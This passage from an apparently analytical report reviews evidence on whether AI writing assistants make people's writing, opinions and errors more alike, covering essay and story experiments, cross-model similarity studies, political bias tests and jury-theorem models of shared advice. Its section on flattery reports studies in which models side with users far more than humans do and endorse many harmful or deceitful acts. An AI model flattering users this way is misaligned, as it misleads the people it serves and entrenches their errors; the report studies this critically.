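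That conclusion goes further than the evidence. No student used the model. The researchers submitted finished essays and accepted its output unchanged, whereas a student might reject half of it or go through several more rounds. The grades also don't measure what an essay claims. Two essays that defend opposite views of the Electoral College can both get a 4 for well-linked paragraphs, and essays that draw on the same few counterarguments can get very different grades for depth.

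Some of the uniformity could come from the grader, if GPT-5 gives a 4 to nearly any essay with competent transitions. Still, the study is good evidence that a vague request for improvement brings weak and strong essays to about the same standard of organization. That matters to a teacher who uses organization to tell students apart, but it doesn't show whether the students' ideas converged.

### What published writing can show

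Published writing shows what people do outside experiments, when their careers depend on the result, but the writers were not randomly assigned to use or avoid a model.

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed 14,262 papers from all 44 proceedings (1982–2026) of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They conclude that the prose did not become more uniform. Between the 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 meetings, a length-matched measure of vocabulary rose by 18.9%, and sentence lengths varied as much as before.

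But both of those measures describe variety within a paper. If every author adopted the same wider vocabulary, the papers would become more alike even as each one became more varied. The most direct measure of homogenization compares papers with one another by counting the four-word sequences they share, and it rose only slightly and temporarily. Kosch and colleagues drew 25 papers at random from each year, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and averaged the results over 60 such draws. From 2009 to 2020, between 0.37% and 0.41% of the distinct sequences appeared in two or more papers. The share was above that range in every year from 2021 to 2025, with a peak of 0.45%, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026.

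The timing makes it hard to blame ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Authors had submitted the papers for CHI 2021 in September 2020, and the first papers whose authors could have used such tools widely appeared in 2024. Something else must have started the rise. ChatGPT and its rivals may have prolonged it, but then the fall in 2026, when use was presumably most widespread, needs explaining. The conference also changed in other ways. It nearly tripled in size, attracted many new authors, published more about AI, and replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021. (The rise in shared phrases remained after the researchers removed sequences that contained AI vocabulary, so the change of subject can't be the whole explanation.)

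Individual words give clearer signs that people used the same tools. The word "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. In 2024 it was almost as common in papers that never mentioned language models as in those that did, so authors weren't just quoting chatbots. Kosch and colleagues think it is more likely that newer models use the word less than that authors stopped using models.

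Even simple counts can mislead. An early version of the shared-phrase count showed a decline in recent years, but the researchers then noticed that it included the publisher's copyright notice. The notice appeared in 20 of the 25 papers they had drawn for 2020, but in only 6% of all papers from 2019.

Sourati and colleagues give a more pessimistic account of the wider evidence. Their review reports that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and that college admissions essays converge on the stories institutions favor. These trends show what changed and roughly when. To attribute the change to language models, researchers would also need to know who used one, or find a similar group of writers who had no access.

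Simply comparing forums before and after ChatGPT isn't enough to isolate its effect, because the comparison will also include the effects of news events in 2023 and 2024. Liu and Shu studied comments in two political Reddit forums around 30 events chosen in advance. Comments from different threads became more alike in the week of an event and the week after, because people were discussing the same thing. The effect had disappeared by the sixth week.

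### When similarity is really length

Liu and Shu also raise a more basic objection, that some embedding measures are so sensitive to text length that a change in length can look like a change in what people say. Their main example is an earlier study by Liu, which reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while liberals' comments changed far less.

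The problem starts with DeBERTa, the encoder in that study. Its developers did not train it to compare the meanings of texts, and the vectors it produces point in similar directions. The cosine similarity between two random comments averages 0.92, even if they are unrelated. For mpnet, an encoder trained for such comparisons, the average is 0.11.

Each arrow, of length 1, can be treated as the sum of a common part that all comments share and an individual part at right angles to it. If the common part has length c and the individual parts are unrelated to one another, the cosine between two comments is c² on average. Longer comments have a larger common part, probably because the encoder averages over all the words in a comment, so each word's peculiarities have less effect. If c rises from 0.95 to 0.98, the average cosine rises from about 0.90 to 0.96, even though nobody has copied anyone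 or changed their mind.

Real comments behave in much the same way. Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and cut each to its first 10 words, then its first 20, and so on up to 150. The writers and topics were the same at every length, yet the average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. That increase is eight times the shift that the earlier study reported among conservatives.

The conservatives' comments shortened from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed at about that length. Their measured similarity therefore fell for three years and levelled off. The earlier analysis extended the falling line past 2022 and counted the gap between that line and the actual, flat figures as a jump in similarity in late 2022.

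To test how much length alone could explain, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month. The replacements kept none of the original topics, authors or politics, but still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When the researchers compared only comments of similar length, they found no reliable difference with any of three encoders.

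The same thing happened on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, except that the texts there grew longer. On its Unix & Linux site, the average answer went from 95 to 110 words after ChatGPT's release, and similarity as measured with DeBERTa rose by a large amount. It rose even more for random answers of the same lengths.

### Which findings survive?

The objection is most serious for studies that follow a website or a type of document over time, because people's texts get longer or shorter for many reasons. Liu and Shu rated 31 studies for their exposure to the problem. They rated 6 of the 12 studies that compared periods at medium risk or higher, including work on online petitions, product reviews and admissions essays, compared with 4 of the 19 that compared groups at one time. Such a rating means the conditions for the error are present, but only a reanalysis can show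 whether it occurred.

Random assignment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an assistant can itself change how much people write. The AI-assisted stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were 10–17% longer than the others. When Liu and Shu measured those stories again with three encoders, they still found an effect of 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations. With length held constant, the estimate from DeBERTa was 0.21 (p = 0.06). Liu and Shu say that the effect survives, which is fair for the experiment as a whole, though the DeBERTa result alone could be due to chance. I trust the direction of the original result more than its size.

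A common correction reversed the result for Doshi and Hauser's stories, making the AI-assisted stories appear more varied than the human ones. The correction subtracts the average embedding vector from each text's vector, then rescales what remains to length 1. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so the subtraction left them with shorter vectors, and rescaling magnified small, meaningless differences between them.

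Text length is less of a concern for other findings. Li and colleagues checked for a link between diversity and length in their stories and found none (a correlation of −0.004). Padmakumar and He asked everyone for essays of about the same length and measured vocabulary as well as similarity. The CHI study used no embeddings and matched its papers on length before counting shared phrases. The result from the graded student essays doesn't depend on embeddings either, although a grader can also favour longer texts. Length doesn't affect the finding that nine people gave a toy the same name.

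Embeddings can also make texts look more varied than they are. In the all-AI chains, 44% of the changes that Li and colleagues coded were paraphrases. Rewording a story changes its embedding and can raise its diversity score, even if the events stay the same. So diversity scores reflect both wording and meaning, even with a good encoder that handles length well.

### Similar words and similar beliefs

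Two people who use the same assistant to polish their letters can end up with the same phrases but opposite demands. Much of the evidence from published writing concerns wording rather than opinions. The CHI study counted words and phrases, and it describes earlier work by Sourati and others on 880,000 texts in which style converged while the core content stayed the same. The improved links between paragraphs in the student essays are also weak evidence of what the students think.

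The brainstorming studies measured ideas, and so did Padmakumar and He when they compared the content of essays as well as the vocabulary. The story experiments measured something between wording and opinion, since a plot is an idea but not usually an opinion. Among the experiments in which people wrote with a model, the essays are the most relevant to this report because people were giving their views on real questions. But the essays became more alike because of the model's sentences, which the writers had accepted but might not have defended later.

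The experiment with Indian and American writers shows how hard it is to infer people's beliefs from what they write. In a cartoon in the paper, someone means to name the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan as a favourite celebrity but settles for a suggestion of Sylvester Stallone. That person's text has moved towards an American norm, but their taste in films may not have changed.

The autocomplete experiments collected people's opinions, but the reported results show how the average shifted, not whether opinions became less varied. To connect the two kinds of evidence, an experiment would have to record people's reasons and conclusions after they finished writing, without access to the assistant, and check whether both had converged.

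## Do assistants from different companies push people in the same direction?

In the opinion experiments, researchers told each assistant which side to take, which companies generally don't do. People also choose among several companies' assistants, and if those assistants leaned in opposite directions, their slants would largely cancel out. Researchers have tested whether different companies' assistants lean the same way by giving many models the same open-ended request and comparing the replies.

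### Do different models have the same ideas?

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven organizations, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3. The tasks were to list creative uses for an object such as a hammer, to write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before, and to name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. They then used embeddings to measure how far apart the answers were for each pair of people and each pair of models. A greater distance means more variety.

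| Test | Average distance between people | Average distance between models |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Chain of words | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Individually, the models did about as well as people and scored slightly higher for originality on two of the three tests. A user who saw only one model's list would have no reason to suspect that the other models' lists were similar.

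As with the short stories, differences in length could distort this comparison, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the first test until the models' answers were about as short as people's. When they compared only one-word uses, the gap was smaller but still present (0.85 for people, 0.71 for models). The third test asks everyone for exactly ten words, and the models' answers were still more alike than people's.

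Switching to another company's model added almost no variety. In the first test, five versions of Llama were 0.441 apart on average and the seven unrelated models were 0.445 apart, although a test with so few models could miss a modest difference. Asking the models for bold answers and promising $200 for the top score raised the distance between them from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the distance between humans.

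Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 requests that people had sent to a chatbot, all with many possible good answers, and had 25 models each answer every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Replies to a request for a metaphor about time appeared to form two clusters, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

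Unlike Wenger and Kenett, Jiang and colleagues had no human replies for comparison, only the similarity between replies to different requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a topic and a format. Using replies from 43 of the original models, they looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models in the original study.

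Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. So some convergence remains under the stricter comparison. But the 61% comes from replies by the same model, so we can't use it to judge how much convergence remains between models.

Schaeffer and colleagues got a clearer answer by having a language model record what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the replies from the 43 original models and in 81% of those from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Weaving appeared in only 3% of the original replies, so "two clusters" was a poor description, but replies dominated by one metaphor are no less uniform than replies split between two. Two of the newer replies picked at random have about a 65% chance of both mentioning a river.

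Time produced some of the least varied replies of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so that example makes replies look more similar than they usually were. Across all 12, the most common idea made up 48% of the replies that the labelling model could classify. Asking for something unexpected reduced that share to about 34% but did not reliably increase the number of distinct ideas.

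People might compare time to a river nearly as often as the models do, since they have used that metaphor since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to test this, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions and did not use them. The best human comparison is therefore still Wenger and Kenett's. They compared their participants' answers with ones that other researchers had collected in person before language models were common, and found roughly the same variety. However, the models they tested are now old, and listing uses for a hammer is very different from giving a political opinion.

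### Do they take the same political positions?

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested six models in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 107 policy proposals, mostly from online guides that match voters with parties, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces. The tasks came from *IssueBench* (2025), a collection based on real requests to chatbots. Another model rated how far each text supported the proposal, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from −2 to 2. They have not finished checking those ratings against human judgment.

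Across the 107 proposals, the average correlation between two models' positions was 0.77. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took very similar positions. ChatGPT's text was usually neutral, and on 77 proposals most of its replies were balanced. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, differed from the others by writing more conservative text on migration, crime and gender. On a proposal to make health and education staff report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged 1.22 and the other five averaged −0.03.

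With a correlation that high, competition between assistants would offer little protection. In the earlier example, a single assistant that pushed everyone's opinion made the votes of millions vary as much as those of about 40 independent voters. If the public were divided equally among six assistants whose pushes had a correlation of 0.77, that number would rise only to about 50. This assumes that all six assistants push equally hard, which is doubtful because ChatGPT's text is mostly neutral.

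It also assumes that the slant of the text reflects a stable position. On average, the five models other than Grok supported introducing a third legal gender (0.83) but also supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (0.79). When the request was neutral, none of the six models mostly opposed any proposal. One of the "neutral" requests asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites an argument in favour. So the models probably appear to agree partly because they all follow the wording of the request.

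Studies using other methods also find that most models lean the same way. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play in 20 scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok's −8 was not reliably different from zero. *POW* (2025) found that most models lean left and liberal unless the user assigns them a role. Among Swedish parties, the Social Democrats were closest to all six models that Bruinsma and colleagues tested, but none of the differences between parties was statistically reliable.

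Models agree less on foreign affairs. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models, and only GPT-4o and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, took the same position on every issue. In the dispute over the Kuril Islands, DeepSeek and Mistral favoured Russia's claim and the rest favoured Japan's. DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French, so a model's home country can't fully explain the positions.

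### Do they make writers sound alike?

Assistants from different companies can also have similar effects on how a writer comes across. In the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues, more than 10,000 readers rated the AI-assisted and unassisted political paragraphs on 29 qualities. On 18 of the 20 qualities rated from 0 to 100, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all changed readers' impressions in the same direction, and no two models had reliable effects in opposite directions. The average size of the change was also almost identical across the three models, at 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points.

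Readers found paragraphs written with AI 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer than those written without it. The writers seemed 9.6 points more optimistic and a little less angry. They also seemed better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers.

The writers also seemed more like one another on 22 of the 29 qualities. For example, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5. People whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points, while those who already seemed confident gained about 3. Some of that difference may be chance, because a paragraph that happens to get harsh readers will tend to get a higher score when rated again. But that doesn't explain why the overall spread shrank.

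Political stance is an exception because the assistants exaggerate it. Supporters and opponents of a policy may end up with the same fluent, confident tone but appear to disagree more than they do.

The average change was smaller when the writer contributed more. It was 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating of the writer's opinion, and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. Röttger and colleagues also tried to stop the models from exaggerating people's views. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no reliable effect (6.2 points of exaggeration instead of 7.4). They then trained two models to predict how readers would judge a writer's stance, had the assistant produce several paragraphs, and picked the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's own view. This reduced the exaggeration to 3.4 points.

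Writers preferred the more faithful AI paragraphs to their own 49% of the time, down from 59%, probably because these paragraphs also sounded less confident and less clear. This may help explain why rival companies' assistants are so similar. If people prefer confident, upbeat prose and each company trains its model to produce what people prefer, the models will tend to become similar without any coordination.

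### Flattery pulls the other way

People also like to hear that they are right, so training for approval can produce models that agree too readily with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This should work against convergence, because users with different views will each find support for their own.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed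 47% of a set of statements describing harmful, deceitful or illegal acts.

The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did. Stanford University's (2026) summary of the study says this covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts, so it appears to be an average of 48 and 51 percentage points. The Reddit gap is partly a product of the design, because the researchers chose only posts with a verdict against the writer, which set the human rate at zero. The advice requests are the fairer comparison, and the gap there is almost as large.

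In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or criticized them. On a seven-point scale, people whose model took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends than those whose model criticized them. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment had no neutral group, so the critical model may have caused part of the gap by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues say a neutral comparison was hard to set up because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

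Flattery by assistants can keep people's errors from coinciding without making anyone better informed. Suppose two flatmates quarrel over a bill, and each asks an assistant who is to blame. If both assistants flatter their users, each flatmate becomes more certain that the other is at fault. If only one of them is to blame, one flatmate is now more confident in a correct belief and the other in a mistaken one, so their errors are negatively correlated.

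### Which effect is stronger?

None of these studies measured the combined effect on a population. The Swedish study had no human users, Röttger and colleagues did not track changes in the writers' own opinions, and Cheng and colleagues heard from only one side of each quarrel, so they could not tell whether the two sides moved apart. The combined effect probably depends on what people use the assistant for, and especially on how much it knows about their views.

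People who ask for help with a draft often say which side they are on. In the Swedish study, 83–93% of the models' texts supported the proposal when the request called it a good idea, and 97–99% opposed it when the request called it a bad one. The help should therefore usually leave a user's conclusion unchanged, while making the tone and perhaps the supporting ideas more like everyone else's. The models' default positions matter more for undecided people, because their requests don't give the model a side to follow.

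Assistants have less opportunity to flatter users who ask factual questions. Someone who asks what a carbon tax does may reveal no opinion, and will probably get much the same answer as everyone else, whether or not it is right. Even a user who reveals a view won't always get support for it. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), Grok 4.3 went along with a user's moderate stance on climate policy more than GPT-5.4 mini did in writing tasks, but neither model readily did so when the user asked for its own opinion. Both also leaned clearly towards Ukraine on the war with Russia.

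Flattery is likely to be the strongest influence when people ask for personal advice. The user tells one side of the story, the other party isn't there to object, and the model can rarely check independently what happened. People in conflict may well grow further apart even if they use the same product, because it may side with each of them.

Flattery could also hide a common shift in opinion without preventing it. Suppose one person stands at −6 and another at 6 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the assistants' default position is 5. Suppose also that using an assistant moves each person a tenth of the way towards 5, while flattery moves them away from zero by a tenth of their starting position. The first person moves up by 1.1 and back down by 0.6, ending at −5.5. The second moves down by 0.1 and up by 0.6, ending at 6.5. Both have moved up by half a point, but they are still 12 points apart,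 so a researcher who measured only the spread of opinion would find no change.

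## Does shared advice give people the same errors and make groups less accurate?

People also ask assistants questions that have right answers, such as whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. If the assistant is right more often than they are, its advice will make them more accurate on average, but they will also tend to be wrong whenever it is wrong. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) argues that decision aids in general raise individual accuracy but risk making a crowd's predictions less varied. A simple model of voting shows how a group can become less accurate even when every member becomes more accurate.

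### A hundred and one people with one assistant

Suppose the 101 voters from the jury theorem, who are each right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, all have an assistant that is right 80% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. On each question, each voter follows the assistant with probability one half and otherwise relies on their own judgment. Suppose also that all the questions are equally hard and that the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the voters' own.

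Each person is now right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time, up from 60%.

When the assistant is right, everyone who follows it votes correctly, as do 60% of the others. That gives about 81 correct votes out of 101, so the majority is almost certain to be right. When the assistant is wrong, only 60% of the others vote correctly, which gives about 30 correct votes and leaves the majority almost no chance of being right. The majority is therefore right about as often as the assistant, 80% of the time, down from about 98% without it.

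The same assistant helps a group of three, raising the chance that its majority is right from about 65% to 76%. Three people have few chances to outvote one another's mistakes, so they lose little when the assistant gives them the same errors. With these numbers, the assistant makes groups of up to 17 people more accurate and groups of 19 or more less accurate.

The assisted group's mistakes also look more convincing. The average vote is 61 to 40 for the right answer without the assistant, but about 71 to 30 for the wrong answer when the assistant misleads the group. Anyone who saw only that second count and assumed people had voted independently would be very confident in the wrong answer.

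### How much reliance is too much?

Let p be a person's unaided accuracy and π the probability that they follow the assistant. When the assistant is wrong, a person can be right only by relying on their own judgment and getting the answer right, which has probability (1 − π) × p. A large majority will overrule the assistant's mistake if that probability is above one half:

(1 − π) × p > 1/2, which means π < 1 − 1/(2p)

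If people follow the assistant on more than a certain share of questions, the majority of a large group is right only when the assistant is. That threshold is one question in six for people who are right 60% of the time on their own, and one in three for people who are right 75% of the time. It can never exceed one half, because beyond that the followers outvote everyone else. The assistant's accuracy doesn't affect the threshold, but it determines how often the group is wrong once people exceed it.

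| How often people follow the assistant | One person right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 65% | 98% |
| 1 question in 10 | 62% | 68% | 96% |
| 1 in 6 | 63% | 69% | 90% |
| 1 in 4 | 65% | 71% | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Always | 80% | 80% | 80% |

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general version of this result. As a group grows, its majority's error rate approaches the probability that some shared cause pushes members' accuracy below 50%. If people follow the assistant half the time, they are only 30% accurate when it is wrong, so the majority's error rate approaches the assistant's own, 20%. If they follow it one time in ten, they are still 54% accurate when it is wrong. Their errors are still correlated, but the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be right even when the assistant is wrong.

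Voting theorists studied this situation long before language models existed. According to Karge's history, Boland, Proschan and Tong in 1989 introduced an "opinion leader" who was exactly as accurate as the voters. Goodin and Spiekermann later allowed the leader to be better or worse than the voters, and worked out when a large majority stops being reliable.

More recent work by Karge and others covers questions with more than two options. If voters choose the right answer more often than any other by a margin of Δp, the threshold is Δp / (Δp + 1). With two options and 60% accuracy, the margin is 0.2, which gives one in six again. Suppose instead that there are five options, and 40% of unaided people choose the right one while 15% choose each of the others. The threshold is then one in five, slightly higher even though most unaided people are wrong, because their mistakes are split among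 four options. The assistant's followers can still tip the group to a wrong answer because they all make the same mistake.

### How strongly the errors correlate

Karge also derives the correlation between two people's votes:

r = π² × a × (1 − a) / (m × (1 − m))

where a is the assistant's accuracy and m is each person's accuracy with its help. The follow rate is squared because the assistant links two people's answers only when both of them follow it. In the example, r = 0.25 × 0.16 / 0.21, or about 0.19. Two people who are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on 9% of questions if their errors were independent, but with the shared assistant they are both wrong on 13%.

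By the formula for the effective number of votes, these 101 people provide as much information as about five independent people. However, a majority of five independent people with the same accuracy would be right slightly more often than a majority of the 101 (84% of the time).

### When is the trade worth making?

When people act on their own answers rather than on a group vote, the assistant is worth using whenever it is more accurate than they are. If 101 patients each decide about a medicine, on average about 71 will decide correctly with the assistant, compared with 61 without it. The drawback is that on one question in five, about 71 of the patients will be wrong at once.

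If members of a large voting group rely on the assistant beyond the threshold, it must be more accurate than the unaided majority to improve the group's accuracy. In the example, it would need to be right more than 98% of the time, and the group could then ask the assistant instead of voting.

But that comparison flatters the unaided group, because real people's errors are seldom independent to begin with. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between the errors of human forecasters. At 0.2, a group of 101 has only about five effective votes before anyone has opened an assistant. (Those correlations include the effect of some questions being harder than others.)

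An assistant can even make a group more accurate when its members tend to be wrong about the same problems. In the earlier example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, a majority of 10,001 people was right on only about 51% of all problems, because each person was right just 49% of the time on the difficult half. If each person ignores the assistant on easy problems but follows it on a random half of the difficult ones, where it is right 80% of the time, the majority is right on about 90% of all problems.

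This works because they follow the assistant only where their own judgment is poor. People who could often tell when the assistant was wrong could also follow it much more often than the threshold suggests, because the threshold applies to how often they follow its mistakes. The effect on a group therefore depends heavily on how people respond to bad advice.

### How often do people adopt an AI's mistakes?

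*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in total. None of the experiments used a language model, but they measured how often people accept an AI's answer and whether its bias affects their later judgments.

In the first experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. An initial group of 50 people answered "sad" 53% of the time. When the researchers trained an image-recognition program on those answers, it amplified the small bias and answered "sad" 65% of the time.

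Another 50 people did the task with this program. They gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own. When the program's answer differed from theirs, they switched 33% of the time. A comparison group who saw answers from other people switched 11% of the time when they saw a different answer.

The label "AI" had a large effect. People who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI switched 32% of the time, while people who saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person switched 17% of the time.

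The switching rate can be used as π in the shared-adviser model, because people who follow an adviser with probability π will switch with that probability when it disagrees with them. The initial group was right on 63% of the sets, which implies a threshold of about 21%. The switching rate was above that for the AI and below it for human partners. If the model holds, a large group advised by the AI would be right only when the AI was, while a group that switched at the lower rate for a human adviser could still overrule that adviser's mistakes. This calculation is rough because Glickman and Sharot do not report how often people switched to a wrong answer, and some sets of faces were harder to judge than others.

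The program also changed how people judged faces before they saw its answer. Their first answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before they used the program and 56.3% while they used it, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. First answers did not drift among people who knew they were seeing other humans' answers, but they rose from 49.0% "sad" in the first block to 54.6% in the last among those who believed the human answers came from an AI. Closing the assistant may therefore not restore independence straight away, although the experiments did not test how long the bias lasts.

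Good advice carried over too in a second experiment, in which people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, they reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's. Working with one that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their own overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to where people started, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more, which would make it harder to correct for the misleading one.

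The commercial image generator Stable Diffusion showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. In one experiment, people who had viewed these pictures picked a white man as the likeliest financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. The figure hardly changed in a control group who viewed abstract patterns. Such pictures push everyone who sees them in the same direction, so a shared source could correlate people's errors.

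### Forecasters with a language model

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested individual and group accuracy in the same experiment. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Everyone could consult an assistant while forecasting.

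Two of the assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed one to reason as highly accurate forecasters do, and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. They gave the control group a much weaker model and instructed it not to make forecasts. They took the median of each group's forecasts. The table gives the average error, in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question.

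| | Weak assistant (control) | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Pooled error, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individual error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Pooled error, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved individual forecasts by about a quarter, and neither harmed the pooled forecast. But the Bitcoin question strongly affected these averages. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and gave answers that were far too low. Users of the overconfident assistant made this mistake less often, and their median forecast was about 100,000 times higher than the other groups'. The control group's forecasts on this question show that people can share a large error without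 sharing any advice.

With the Bitcoin question excluded, the overconfident assistant's results matched the shared-adviser model's prediction. Its users' individual errors were 30% smaller than the control group's, but their pooled error was nearly twice as large. When asked directly, the assistant gave forecasts that were too high on every question, by 13% to 471%, and taking the median doesn't remove an error that most people make in the same direction. The careful assistant improved both individual and pooled forecasts, although its own forecasts were too low on five of the six questions. So imperfect shared advice doesn't necessarily make a crowd less accurate.

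Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that the effect on pooled accuracy is unclear. That is reasonable, because the analysis without Bitcoin covers only five questions and they had not planned it in advance. They also describe the pooling ambiguously. If they took the median of people's errors rather than the error of the median forecast, the pooled figures are little evidence of how accurate crowds were. Since the control group had an assistant too, the experiment can't show how people with no assistant would have done.

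### Advice from outside the crowd

Researchers studied shared influence among people before they studied it with AI. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in Zurich answered questions such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. They worked in groups of 12, gave five estimates for each question and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing.

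When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so the 12 estimates would have given an outsider a poorer idea of where it lay.

The title of the paper suggests that influence made the crowd's estimate worse, which is not what happened. If anything, the combined estimate improved slightly. The researchers use an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

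error of the crowd's average = average individual error − diversity

Errors here are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. If diversity falls while the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen too. Seeing one another's estimates therefore made the students more accurate on average, even though the crowd's accuracy improved little.

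Advice from an assistant could do more harm than sharing the group's own average, because the assistant's errors come from outside the group. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 110 and 150. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100, while the average individual squared error is about 1,167. If each person moves halfway towards the group's average, the individual error falls to about 367 and the group's error stays at 100. If each person instead moves halfway towards an assistant's estimate of 130, the individual error falls to about 667, but the group's average rises to 120 and its error rises to 400.

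An assistant that gave the answer 100 would have improved both. Influence among people can also help or harm. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on the combination of how centralized the influence is and how people's initial estimates are distributed. A language model that millions of people consult is a very centralized influence, although these experiments did not include one.

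### From the experiments to real crowds

The experiments measured how often people adopt an AI's answers, how its bias affects their later judgments and how much advice improves individual accuracy. None of them reports how often two people who used the same assistant made the same mistake. The correlation of 0.19 is therefore the model's prediction under one set of assumptions, and the evidence that shared advice can make a pooled forecast worse comes from one unplanned analysis. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a method for combining human and AI judgments that collects them independently as a precaution against shared errors.

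Spiro looked for the effect outside the laboratory, on the forecasting website Metaculus. He compared the community's forecasts on 179 questions shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with its forecasts on the same questions about three months later. He then asked three language models to forecast those questions, to see whether the community had moved towards the models' forecasts.

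The community had moved towards the models' forecasts, but the correlation was weak (0.20), and those forecasts also tended to point towards the actual outcome. After Spiro accounted for the community's movement towards that outcome, it had moved only about 2% of the remaining distance to the models' forecasts. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to 7%, so the data are compatible with no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

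People on Metaculus are also unlikely to defer to a chatbot, since the community's forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. The site combines forecasts by taking their median, which would barely change if a few people copied an AI. The models that Spiro used did not exist in early 2023, so they are only a stand-in for the advice people could have received then. The result is weak evidence about less expert people who use today's assistants every day.

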